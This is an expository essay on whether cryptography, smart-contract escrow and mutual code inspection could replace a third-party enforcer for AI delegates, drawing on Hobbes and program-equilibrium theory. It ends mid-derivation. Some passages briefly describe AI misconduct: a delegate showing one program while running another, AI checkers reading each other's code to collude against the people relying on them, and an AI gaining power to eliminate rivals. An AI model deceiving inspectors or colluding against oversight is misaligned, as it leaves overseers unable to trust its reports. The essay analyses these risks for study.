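# Credible Commitment Technology as a Substitute for a Third-Party Enforcer

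## The enforcement problem and the technologies offered as a solution

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the person making it either can't break it or would be worse off for doing so. In modern societies, much of the penalty for breaking a promise comes from a third-party enforcer, a person or body outside the agreement with the power to make the parties keep it. For ordinary contracts, this is the state, through its courts and police. Credible commitment technology is a loose name for software, cryptography and specialized hardware that could make promises believable without such an enforcer. The subject has become more important because companies and public agencies are planning for AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for very large numbers of people, and something has to make those agents keep their agreements.

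### Why the second party may not perform

A delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person or organization, called its principal. Suppose that a small surveying firm's delegate has maps to sell and a builder's delegate wants to buy them. One of them has to go first. If the seller's delegate sends the files first, paying for them afterward would only make the builder poorer. If the buyer's delegate cares only about the builder's gain, and nobody will punish it, it keeps the money. The seller's delegate can predict this, so it never sends the files, and a trade that both principals wanted does not happen. Requiring the buyer to pay first would only shift the risk to the buyer.

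When both sides act at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, the same problem becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (breaking the deal) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator (the "temptation"), 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating alone. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

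| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates cooperating. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

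Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The two mixed outcomes are not equilibria either, because the lone cooperator could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Players can end up at mutual defection even if both understand the payoffs and neither is malicious.

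An enforcer changes the players' payoffs. Suppose a court fines every defector 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, as it would be with any fine above 1. If both players expect the fine, neither ever pays it. This restates in modern terms part of Thomas Hobbes's case that agreements need a common power over the parties. But the penalty has the same effect on the payoffs whatever its source. A bond, an asset that a party forfeits if it breaks an agreement, would work as well as a fine, provided that there is a reliable way to decide when a breach has occurred.

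Commitment problems can arise even when no money is involved. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from heavy traffic. A driver wants to cross several lanes, and another driver would leave a gap, but only if the first commits to moving through it rather than staying in it. Both are better off if the first driver can make that promise believable, but stating it is not enough.

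### Keeping a contract and keeping the peace

Enforcers do two jobs that are easy to confuse. The first is enforcing contracts, where the stake is an asset such as a payment, a set of maps, or a building. An asset has a price, its owner can set it aside in advance, and a party that loses it can receive compensation later. The second is keeping the peace, where the stake is a party's survival, or at least its ability to keep acting for itself. A party destroyed in an attack can't collect damages or refuse to deal with the attacker again, and the attacker may now control whatever was supposed to punish it.

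Reputation shows the difference most clearly. Traders who expect to meet again often keep their word without any court, because cheating would lose them future business. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post that came out of work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives two reasons this can fail. If stakes rise over time, almost any agent will behave honestly while they are low, whatever it intends to do later. At the highest stakes, an agent may be able to wipe out its rivals, which would leave it no future business with them to lose. A long record of honest small trades is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do with a chance at conquest.

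Leskelä considers a setting in which several advanced AI systems coexist, none has a decisive advantage, and no outside law binds them all. The nearest human comparison is relations between states. Leskelä cites a standard view in international relations that states cannot avoid war indefinitely, even when all of them would prefer peace, mainly because they have no reliable way to commit to it. The lack of trust also leads them to spend resources in peacetime on arms races and other preparations for attack.

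Most of the technical proposals address contracts, and the claim that they would also keep the peace needs separate support. A payment system that let delegates trade safely would not, by itself, stop one principal from seizing another's computers.

### A delegate for everyone

The problem would matter less if AI remained under the control of a few actors. But several prominent statements describe and recommend a future in which every person has their own very capable AI delegate.

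*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives one of the most detailed accounts of how personal AI delegates could bargain for people. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that neighbors could settle most conflicts by private bargaining if bargaining cost little, and argues that delegates would bring the cost close to nothing. For example, the delegate of a family whose child has asthma might quote a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a truck's delegate would either pay this "clean air fee" or choose another route. Enforcing such a small contract in court could cost more than the contract is worth, so for these cases Krier suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, which holds assets out of both parties' reach until stated conditions are met.

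Krier does not think this removes the need for an enforcer. If the trucking company refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it, which he calls a "non-negotiable role for the state". The state must also protect people from violence, since someone who plans to release a pathogen is not looking for a bargain. Krier concedes a weakness in the arrangement, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, that no one stands above the state to enforce the state's own promises. He proposes to reduce the danger with public prices and automated auditing. This weakness is also one of the better reasons for wanting a substitute for a third-party enforcer.

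Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, signed by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in August 2026, bases the same kind of future on a balance of power. Everyone would have a superintelligent agent, and people with competing interests would check one another. In one thought experiment, justice would suffer if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but courts would work better than they do now if everybody had one. Zuckerberg therefore takes courts for granted. On violence, he relies on police and armies having more weapons and intelligence than private citizens, and expects them to have more computing power too. He does not explain how one agent would hold another to an agreement, so he seems to leave that to existing law.

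The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, wants to move further from existing institutions. *Scaling Trust* (2026) explains the thinking behind a programme to which ARIA has committed nearly £50 million. The programme aims to build infrastructure that uses cryptography and secure hardware to let agents contract with one another at scale and "without intermediaries". Today, ARIA says, two people's agents would probably have to deal through a shared platform that sets the rules and the fees. ARIA also thinks researchers can make progress even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned", that is, incapable or not faithful to what their principals want. If this strong claim holds, secure agreements would not have to wait for trustworthy AI. But ARIA's examples, such as sharing health data, charging for pollution and proving that a lender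 has deleted a financial history, do not concern violence, and ARIA lists the relation between agents and existing institutions as an open question.

So even the advocates of many delegates mostly assume that a third party will enforce agreements. None of these three documents goes so far as to defend doing without such an enforcer entirely.

### Code inspection, escrow and proof

Code inspection is one of three families of technology that might do some of the enforcer's work. A human trader's intentions are hidden, but a delegate runs on software, which another delegate could in principle read and test. ARIA distinguishes white-box access, where one agent sees another's code and can simulate what it will do, from black-box access, where it sees only which outputs follow from which inputs. With white-box access, the surveyor's delegate could check what the builder's delegate does once the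 maps arrive, and make its own cooperation depend on the result. This is the idea behind program equilibrium, a set of programs that can read one another, in which no player gains by submitting a different program. Modern AI systems are hard to inspect this way because training produces huge tables of numbers that nobody designed to be legible. Leskelä compares these systems to brains, and notes that no human could predict even a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain.

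The second family is escrow by smart contract, which depends on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies, with no single owner. To move an asset, its holder signs a request with a secret key. Operators called validators gather these requests into batches called blocks and follow a fixed rule to agree on which block comes next. Each block includes a short fingerprint computed from the block before it, so altering an old entry would change every later fingerprint, and the altered copy would no longer match the others. Falsifying the record therefore requires control over a large part of the network, whereas one dishonest clerk might be able to falsify a traditional ledger.

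A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that holds assets and moves them according to its code. The validators all run the same program on the same inputs, so neither party can stop it or speed it up unless the code allows that. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes one agent hiring another to perform a computation. The hiring agent deposits the payment in the contract, the other submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money. Xu sees the contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court combined. In the sale of the maps, the builder's delegate would have to deposit its money before seeing any files, so it could no longer take the maps without paying.

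Xu has chosen a convenient case, because a program can check a computation. A smart contract can't check on its own whether the maps are accurate, so it needs an oracle, a source of information about events outside the blockchain. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that for complex work the oracle could be an "AI judge", which would compare the result with the contract's terms and return a verdict of pass or fail. That may well be cheaper than a court, but the parties still have to trust the judge.

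The third family lets a delegate prove facts about its behavior without showing all its code to a rival. One method is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it is running. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could use one to show that it had carried out a computation correctly while keeping its data secret. ARIA judges that secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees, while the cryptographic methods are still impractical for many applications.

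*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines proof with escrow. An agent works inside a sealed program, the Airlock, and must attach to every action it requests a mathematical proof that the action keeps the contract's terms in every case the contract's model of the world allows. If the proof fails, the action does not run. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa for at most 2,000 euros, using only hotels rated 7 or more out of 10. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a 300-euro fee. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel is unrated at first and then gets a 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking is never made. Once the agent proves that it has the bookings and the visa, it receives the fee without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses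 the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

The Airlock does not detect greed or trickery, and doesn't need to, because it checks only actions. But the example is an illustration with simplified proofs, and the design so far covers one agent under one contract. The parties also have to trust the program that checks the proofs, the rest of the Airlock's software, and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. For hotel ratings, they accept the rating given by an AI model they chose at signing. The Airlock is still a third party, since it holds the money and the passport. It differs from a court because both sides can inspect its software before they sign.

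### Where the positions part

People who expect these tools to replace an enforcer, and people who don't, disagree on five questions.

1. Can a delegate know which code the other will run? An agent might show one program and run another. It might also, as Leskelä warns, change something in its surroundings before it opens itself to inspection.

2. Does the power to commit bring peace, or better threats? An agent that can bind itself to pay can perhaps also bind itself to attack unless someone pays it. Leskelä suspects that elaborate commitments favor deals, because the target of a threat can decline to help verify it, but thinks that simple automatic devices suit destructive threats well.

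3. How has automated enforcement done so far? Smart contracts have held real money for years, as have bridges, which lock assets on one blockchain and issue claims on them on another. Their failures are evidence about what happens when code has the last word.

4. Who controls the systems that everyone must trust? Somebody makes the chips, writes the software and runs the validators. If a few companies or governments do most of this, the central enforcer may still be there under another name.

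5. Can military force go into escrow? A buyer can lock up a payment before a trade begins. It is much less clear how a state, or an AI system with weapons, could lock up its ability to attack and still be able to defend itself.

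## Hobbes's case that agreements need a common power

A fine and a forfeited bond change the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, so the dilemma alone does not prove that people need a government. Hobbes argues that they do in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English civil wars. He holds that people with no common power over them have no reliable way to secure a promise, and that the only remedy is to give all their force to one person or one assembly.

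### The argument of chapters 13 to 17

Hobbes calls life without a common power the condition of nature, and says it is a condition of war. He counts as war any period when people have no assurance against attack, just as a spell of bad weather includes the time between showers. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party performs later and the other has to trust that party in the meantime.

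1. Everyone can kill everyone. People differ in strength, but the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is safe through strength alone.
2. Without a common power, striking first is reasonable. People want the same things and distrust each other, and some enjoy conquest for its own sake. Even those who would be content with little can't survive for long by defense alone.
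3. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. Words are too weak to hold back greed, ambition and anger unless people also fear some coercive power.
4. Each person judges whether their own fears are reasonable. A covenant that rests on trust between both sides is therefore void on any reasonable suspicion.
5. Nobody can promise away the right to resist deadly force. Someone facing certain death will always prefer the smaller danger of fighting back.
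6. Alliances are not enough. A small one loses to an enemy with a few more people. In a large one, members who follow their own judgment end up fighting each other, at the latest when their common enemy is gone.
7. Therefore, people who want peace need a common power that can punish a breach by more than the breach gains. They create it when each gives up the right of self-government to the same person or assembly, on condition that all the others do too.

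Hobbes qualifies the fourth step by requiring that the suspicion come from something new, because a fear that did not stop a person from promising can't excuse them from performing. On a strict reading, many covenants would then remain valid in the condition of nature. But his conclusion needs the broader statement he makes later, that covenants of mutual trust are invalid wherever either side fears that the other won't perform, and that nothing can remove this fear while the condition of nature lasts.

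Hobbes also allows an exception when one party has already performed. The other party is then bound, even without a court to enforce the covenant. A prisoner of war released on a promise of ransom owes the ransom, because he has already received his life. The problem with covenants therefore lies in the gap between the two parties' performances, which escrow tries to close.

Hobbes considers something like a commitment technology. Two people with no government over them can make each other swear by the god they fear. The oath works like a bond, since the swearer forfeits divine mercy by breaking it. But Hobbes thinks most people fear other people more than invisible powers, so he doesn't expect oaths to hold against strong temptation. This is why he writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

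### A sovereign that promises nothing

In Hobbes's eighteenth chapter, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, every subject covenants with every other subject to create the common power, or sovereign, but none covenants with the sovereign itself. The sovereign couldn't covenant with the people as a body, because they are only a crowd until it exists. If it made a separate covenant with each person, and one subject claimed that it had broken its promise while another denied it, no judge could decide between them, and they would have to settle it by force. A covenant also has only the force that the public sword gives it, and the sovereign holds that sword, so it would have to enforce its promise against itself.

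Since Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, he concludes that a sovereign can never commit injustice. It can commit "iniquity", but its subjects may not punish or depose it. Almost its only restraint is self-interest, since a ruler's strength depends on the vigor of its people. Hobbes answers the objection that this could make subjects miserable by arguing that the worst any government does to its people is barely noticeable compared with the horrors of civil war.

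That reply is weak as a guarantee because it compares bad government only with the worst alternative and depends on the sovereign needing its subjects as taxpayers and soldiers. A government with automated workers and weapons would need its subjects much less. A higher enforcer could not solve the problem either, because whoever could reliably punish the sovereign would then be the sovereign. Krier concedes this weakness in his own proposal. A device that could bind the sovereign would do what no court can do on Hobbes's account.

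Hobbes also admits that sovereigns have no common power above them. He compares kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed at each other, forts on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. Yet he says that this does not cause the misery that war among individuals does, because kings protect their subjects' work. So a few strong parties can coexist for a long time without an enforcer, though always ready to fight.

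### The Foole's question

A person may gain more by breaking a binding covenant than by keeping it. In "Of Other Lawes of Nature," the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes has a character called the Foole raise this problem. The Foole accepts that breaking a covenant is unjust, but asks why it should be unreasonable when the breaker gains by it, especially when the gain is so large, such as a kingdom, that he need no longer fear anyone.

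Hobbes first limits the Foole's case to situations where the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance, because promises with no security on either side are not covenants. He then argues that an act likely to end in ruin is unreasonable even if luck rescues it. The notes for the University of Michigan's *Philosophy 433* suggest a natural reading, that an act's reasonableness depends on the benefit a person could expect beforehand, not on how things turned out.

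Hobbes's main argument is that cheating one's allies is foolish because nobody survives alone in a condition of war. A person who declares such cheating reasonable can enter or stay in a group only by its members' mistake, and he would be foolish to stake his life on their mistakes. Hobbes adds that nobody can reasonably expect to succeed in seizing a kingdom, and that a usurper teaches others to do the same to him.

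The weak point is the word "declares", because a breach can be secret. In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) gives the Foole the ring from Plato's *Republic* that makes its wearer invisible, and adds the power to look like someone else. This Foole makes covenants disguised as someone else and vanishes when it is his turn to perform. Real people can do something similar with disguises and stolen credit card numbers, and a delegate that can open a new account after every fraud may come even closer to the Foole's powers. Vanderschraaf replies that the power of concealment may not last, and that if frauds become too common, people may stop making covenants with anyone, which would punish everyone else along with the Foole.

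### Kavka, Hampton and Gauthier

Three philosophers who published books on the problem in 1986 read it differently. Gregory Kavka treats the condition of nature as a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma (quoted in Haji 1989, *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*). On the Foole, he attributes to Hobbes what Lechner, in *On Silviya Lechner*, calls "rule egoism". A rule egoist follows the general rules that best serve their interests instead of weighing each act separately. People are poor judges of which breaches are safe, and a mistake may be fatal, so the best rule is to keep covenants with those who keep theirs. This argument weakens as an agent's judgment improves, because a delegate that could reliably pick out the safe breaches would have less reason to follow the rule.

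A further difficulty, according to Haji, is that if people in the condition of nature can't keep covenants, they also seem unable to keep the one that sets up a sovereign, since each would like the others to disarm first. According to Zenzinger's *Critical Notice*, Jean Hampton answers that creating a sovereign isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone would like to rule but prefers any single ruler to none. Once most people back a candidate, a holdout faces the combined force of the ruler and everybody else, so surrender becomes the best choice. People could choose the candidate by voting in rounds and moving their votes to the likely winner.

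Hampton blames the original conflict on shortsightedness. Some people don't see that they will deal with each other again, or don't care enough about it. Farsighted people would cooperate with each other, but they can't tell who else is farsighted, so they defect in self-defense. Zenzinger objects that moving one's vote over several rounds requires the foresight that shortsighted people lack. If nearly everyone is farsighted, there is little conflict and little need for a sovereign, and if few are, they may be too weak to control the rest.

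In his worked examples, he adds overlapping probabilities and gets totals above 1, so his exact thresholds are unreliable. It still holds after correction that the better farsighted people can recognize each other, the fewer of them are needed to make cooperation their best choice.

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) bases his answer to the Foole on such recognition. He contrasts a "straightforward maximizer", who always chooses the action with the highest payoff, with a "constrained maximizer", who gives up that gain for a fair cooperative outcome when it can expect others to do the same. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier table, and everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Two constrained maximizers then get 2 each, while a straightforward maximizer gets only 1 from anyone. If dispositions are hidden, the straightforward maximizer gets 3 from every constrained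 maximizer it meets. Constraint is therefore the better strategy only if people can read one another well enough. Being able to read a delegate's code would help Gauthier's argument more than the other two.

Haji finds Gauthier's defense flawed, and concludes that in some situations people may have to act either immorally or irrationally.

All these reconstructions assume self-interested people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that scholars now widely reject the view that Hobbes based his moral theory on an egoistic view of human motives. The assumption of self-interest may fit a delegate better than it fits most people, since a delegate can be built to pursue only one principal's interest.

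### When repeated dealing is enough

Vanderschraaf thinks Hobbes's reply is most naturally read as an early version of the "folk theorems" of game theory, which show that players who expect to meet often enough can sustain cooperation without an enforcer. In the simplest case, two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, with probability δ of another round after each one. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever.

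A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 once, and 1 in every later round, for a total of

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Cheating gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, and when δ is 1/2 the players expect one later round on average. The threat to defect forever is believable because once both players are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

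Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however likely the next round is, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Cooperation can also fail if there is a known limit on the number of rounds, an objection that Vanderschraaf credits to Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If everyone knows that there can't be more than a million rounds, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the millionth, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. For repetition to work in larger groups, people also have to know who has cheated whom. In CoopEval, a test of cooperation among AI language models, repetition worked poorly when partners changed.

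### Order without a sovereign

People have nevertheless kept order this way for long periods. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom describes villages that managed shared pastures and irrigation for centuries, using their own monitors and penalties that rose for repeat offenders. Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law* (1991) found that ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over damage by stray cattle mostly through neighborly norms and gossip, often without knowing what the law said.

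Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders is especially close to the case of delegates, because it concerns agents who acted for distant principals. The traders were Jewish merchants around the eleventh-century Mediterranean, whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Egypt would ship goods to an agent in, say, Sicily, who was supposed to sell them and send back the money. The agent could keep some of it or lie about the price, and suing overseas was slow and uncertain. According to Greif, the merchants hired agents from within their group, reported misconduct in their letters, and all refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. In about 1055, they learned that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the trader.

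It is uncertain how far this counts against Hobbes. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the Maghribi traders relied on courts more than Greif allows. Ostrom's villages and Ellickson's ranchers also lived under governments that would have stepped in against murder. The evidence that reputation can enforce contracts is good, but the evidence that it can keep the peace is much weaker.

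Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes a case that is harder for Hobbes to explain. On quiet sectors of the Western Front in the First World War, enemy units avoided killing each other by shelling at predictable hours or aiming to miss. No common power ruled both sides, and their own commanders wanted them to fight. The truces lasted because the same units faced each other for weeks and each could retaliate after any attack. They broke down when headquarters ordered raids. So armed enemies can restrain themselves without a sovereign, at least while neither can destroy the other in a single attack.

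### When one betrayal eliminates the victim

The condition δ ≥ 1/2 assumes the victim can still retaliate. Let *w* be what a betrayer gets in each later round. Cooperation then requires 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + *w*δ, or δ ≥ 1/(3 − *w*). Permanent retaliation keeps *w* at 1, so the threshold is 1/2. But a betrayer that eliminates the victim may take over its money, land or computers. If these raise *w* to 1.5, the threshold is 2/3. If they raise *w* to 2 or more, betrayal yields more than cooperation however likely the next round is.

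Elimination also makes suspicion more dangerous. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a player is unsure whether the other will retaliate only if betrayed or will betray it at once. In the ordinary game, cooperating with a retaliator brings 20 in total and defecting brings 12, while against a betrayer cooperating brings 9 and defecting 10. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of meeting a betrayer is below 8/9. Now suppose a betrayed cooperator is destroyed and gets nothing, the survivor then gets 1.5 a round, and two players who both defect both survive, with the same payoffs as before. The limit drops to about 1/4, which illustrates Hobbes's case for striking first. Bargaining models of war study related commitment problems between states.

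Other players might still punish the survivor, and Hobbes counts on this when he says that a covenant-breaker cast out of society will perish. His reply to the Foole therefore depends on his first premise, that any few people can kill anyone, which means no usurper is secure. If one AI system, or its owner, became strong enough to ignore all the others combined, that premise would be false, and Hobbes's reply would fail in the case the Foole cared about most.

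### The premises that commitment technology denies

Each family of commitment technology attacks a different part of the argument for a common power.

| Hobbes's premise | Technology that denies it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever performs first has no assurance | Escrow by smart contract | The other side's payment is already locked up |
| Words bind only through fear of a coercive power | Code inspection | The delegate's promise is the program it will run |
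| Each side judges its own fears, so suspicion voids the covenant | Attestation and proofs of behavior | Both sides can check the same evidence |
| Everyone can kill everyone | None | |
| Striking first is reasonable | None directly | |
| Nobody can promise away the right to resist deadly force | None | |

Hobbes warns in *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* that a ruler who keeps the courts but gives away the army judges in vain, because nobody carries out the judgments. A smart contract used for escrow avoids this problem because it both determines who should be paid and makes the payment, but it can do this only with assets it already holds.

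Inspecting a delegate's code might make striking first less tempting by showing that the delegate has no plan to attack. But it would not remove the competition that gives the principal a reason to change that plan later. Designers could also write a delegate that never resists its own shutdown, a promise Hobbes thought no human could make. The principal, however, will still resist being killed or conquered, and can replace the delegate with one that fights.

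## The case for mutual code inspection

Gauthier's answer to the Foole requires a way to tell who will cooperate, and reading a delegate's code could provide one. Since the 1980s, game theorists, logicians and computer scientists have studied what players could achieve if they read each other's programs before acting. Their main result is that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, even without a court, a bond or any prospect of meeting again.

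### A game played by submitting programs

Take an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and call it the base game. In the program game built on it, the principals don't choose actions themselves. Each submits a program, which receives the other program's source code (its full text) and then outputs an action in the base game. Write run(p, q) for the action that program p outputs after reading program q. If the first player submits p and the second submits q, the first player's payoff is

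U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

where u₁ is that player's payoff in the base game. The second player's payoff, U₂, follows the same pattern. A pair of programs (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p, and

U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every program q.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the choices are programs. Every program has to finish and output an action whatever it reads, or the payoffs would be undefined. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) ensures this by allowing only programs without loops.

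In the base game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting does not change the other player's action. In the program game, the other player's program reads the new program and may defect in response, even though the players meet only once and act at the same time.

The idea of mutual code inspection grew out of an older argument for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two perfectly rational players in the same position should reach the same answer, as two good students would when adding the same numbers. Each is therefore choosing between a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and should cooperate. But neither player can be sure that the other reasons this way. If the players are programs, each can check by reading the other's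 code.

In the 1980s, the economist Ken Binmore modeled players as computer programs that exchange their code before the game, although he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Ariel Rubinstein covered such games in a 1998 book. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with the idea, but McAfee's paper is four years older. Tennenholtz named the equilibrium and proved a general theorem about it. He starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file, which other programs can read and compare with their own text.

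### Cooperating only with an exact copy

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all use essentially the same program. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

Suppose the surveyor and the builder both submit this program. The texts match, so both delegates cooperate and get 2. If the builder submits anything else, the texts differ and the surveyor's program defects. The builder then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 2. The same holds for the surveyor, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

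The temptation payoff of 3 doesn't affect this argument, because no player can ever get it against this program. The pair would still be an equilibrium if the temptation were 3 million. The repeated game doesn't offer this protection against a betrayer that eliminates its victim. So code inspection, if it worked, could help with keeping the peace as well as with contracts, at least where "defecting" means staying armed and a player who stays armed is safe from attack.

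However, the program is very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that changing a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, is enough to break the equilibrium. If the builder's programmer adds a comment, the two texts differ and both programs defect. The same happens if one program is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

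A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. The exact-copy program is useful mainly as a proof that cooperation is possible. It would suit few principals other than those who can agree beforehand on one standard text.

### What the two folk theorems allow

Tennenholtz's general theorem depends on how badly the other players can punish someone. Player i's threat point, vᵢ, is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i when player i makes the best possible reply:

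vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over player i's actions of uᵢ).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 1 for both players, because the best reply to a defector is to defect. A set of payoffs is individually rational if everyone gets at least their threat point, and feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly random, produces it. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones.

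He extends the exact-copy program to reach a given set of payoffs. Each player is supposed to submit the same text, which contains a target strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, the programs play the target strategies. If player j's text differs, the other programs play the strategies that hold j to vⱼ. The target gives j at least that much, so j has no reason to deviate. This resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, except that the punishment comes in the same round as the deviation.

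Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a related "commitment folk theorem", published in 2010, in which players choose commitment devices such as programs, legal contracts or published pricing policies. The players can toss coins when they choose their devices, whereas in Tennenholtz's model the programs can toss coins while they run (Critch, Dennis and Russell, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022).

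The commitment folk theorem also covers correlated play, in which the players' random choices depend on each other. Suppose two delegates want the same parking space and a collision would hurt both. If each tosses its own coin, both will sometimes drive in. With correlated play, a single toss decides which delegate takes the space and which stays away. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) also allows a general model of computation, in which payoffs shrink as programs take longer to run.

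All these theorems allow bad outcomes as well as good ones to be sustained. Mutual defection gives both players exactly their threat point of 1, so it remains an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than that against one that always defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which no player randomizes is also a program equilibrium. They also list every equilibrium for a set of eight programs. In one group the players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. There is also an equilibrium in which both cooperate with probability 11/18.

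Lopsided deals are also possible. Suppose the surveyor's delegate always cooperates and the builder's defects 40% of the time. The surveyor gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and the builder gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Both are above 1, so some program equilibrium has this outcome. The surveyor may resent these terms, but if it submits any other program, the builder's program defects and the surveyor gets at most 1. Whether commitment leads to peace or to threats depends heavily on which equilibrium the players would reach, which is a separate problem.

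An outcome that is good for the players may be bad for everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working-paper version of the article by Kalai and his coauthors, gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, at the customers' expense. Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI systems that check each other's work. If each system has an incentive to report the other, staying silent is "cooperation" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and reading each other's code could help them collude against the people who rely on the checks.

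### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that cooperates with any suitable partner, however the partner's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in which logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers.

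If the formal system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, although one might expect both proof searches to fail because each program seems to be waiting for proof that the other will go first. When Critch, Dennis and Russell put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% predicted defection after some five minutes of discussion in small groups.

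The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ p for "the formal system proves p", and □p for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of p exists. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p.

In words, Löb's theorem is that if a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", then it can also prove p. This is surprising because that premise looks harmless, and we believe it about every statement in a system we trust. But a sound system can't prove it about every statement. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

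Barasz and colleagues credit the original proof to Vladimir Slepnev. For two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

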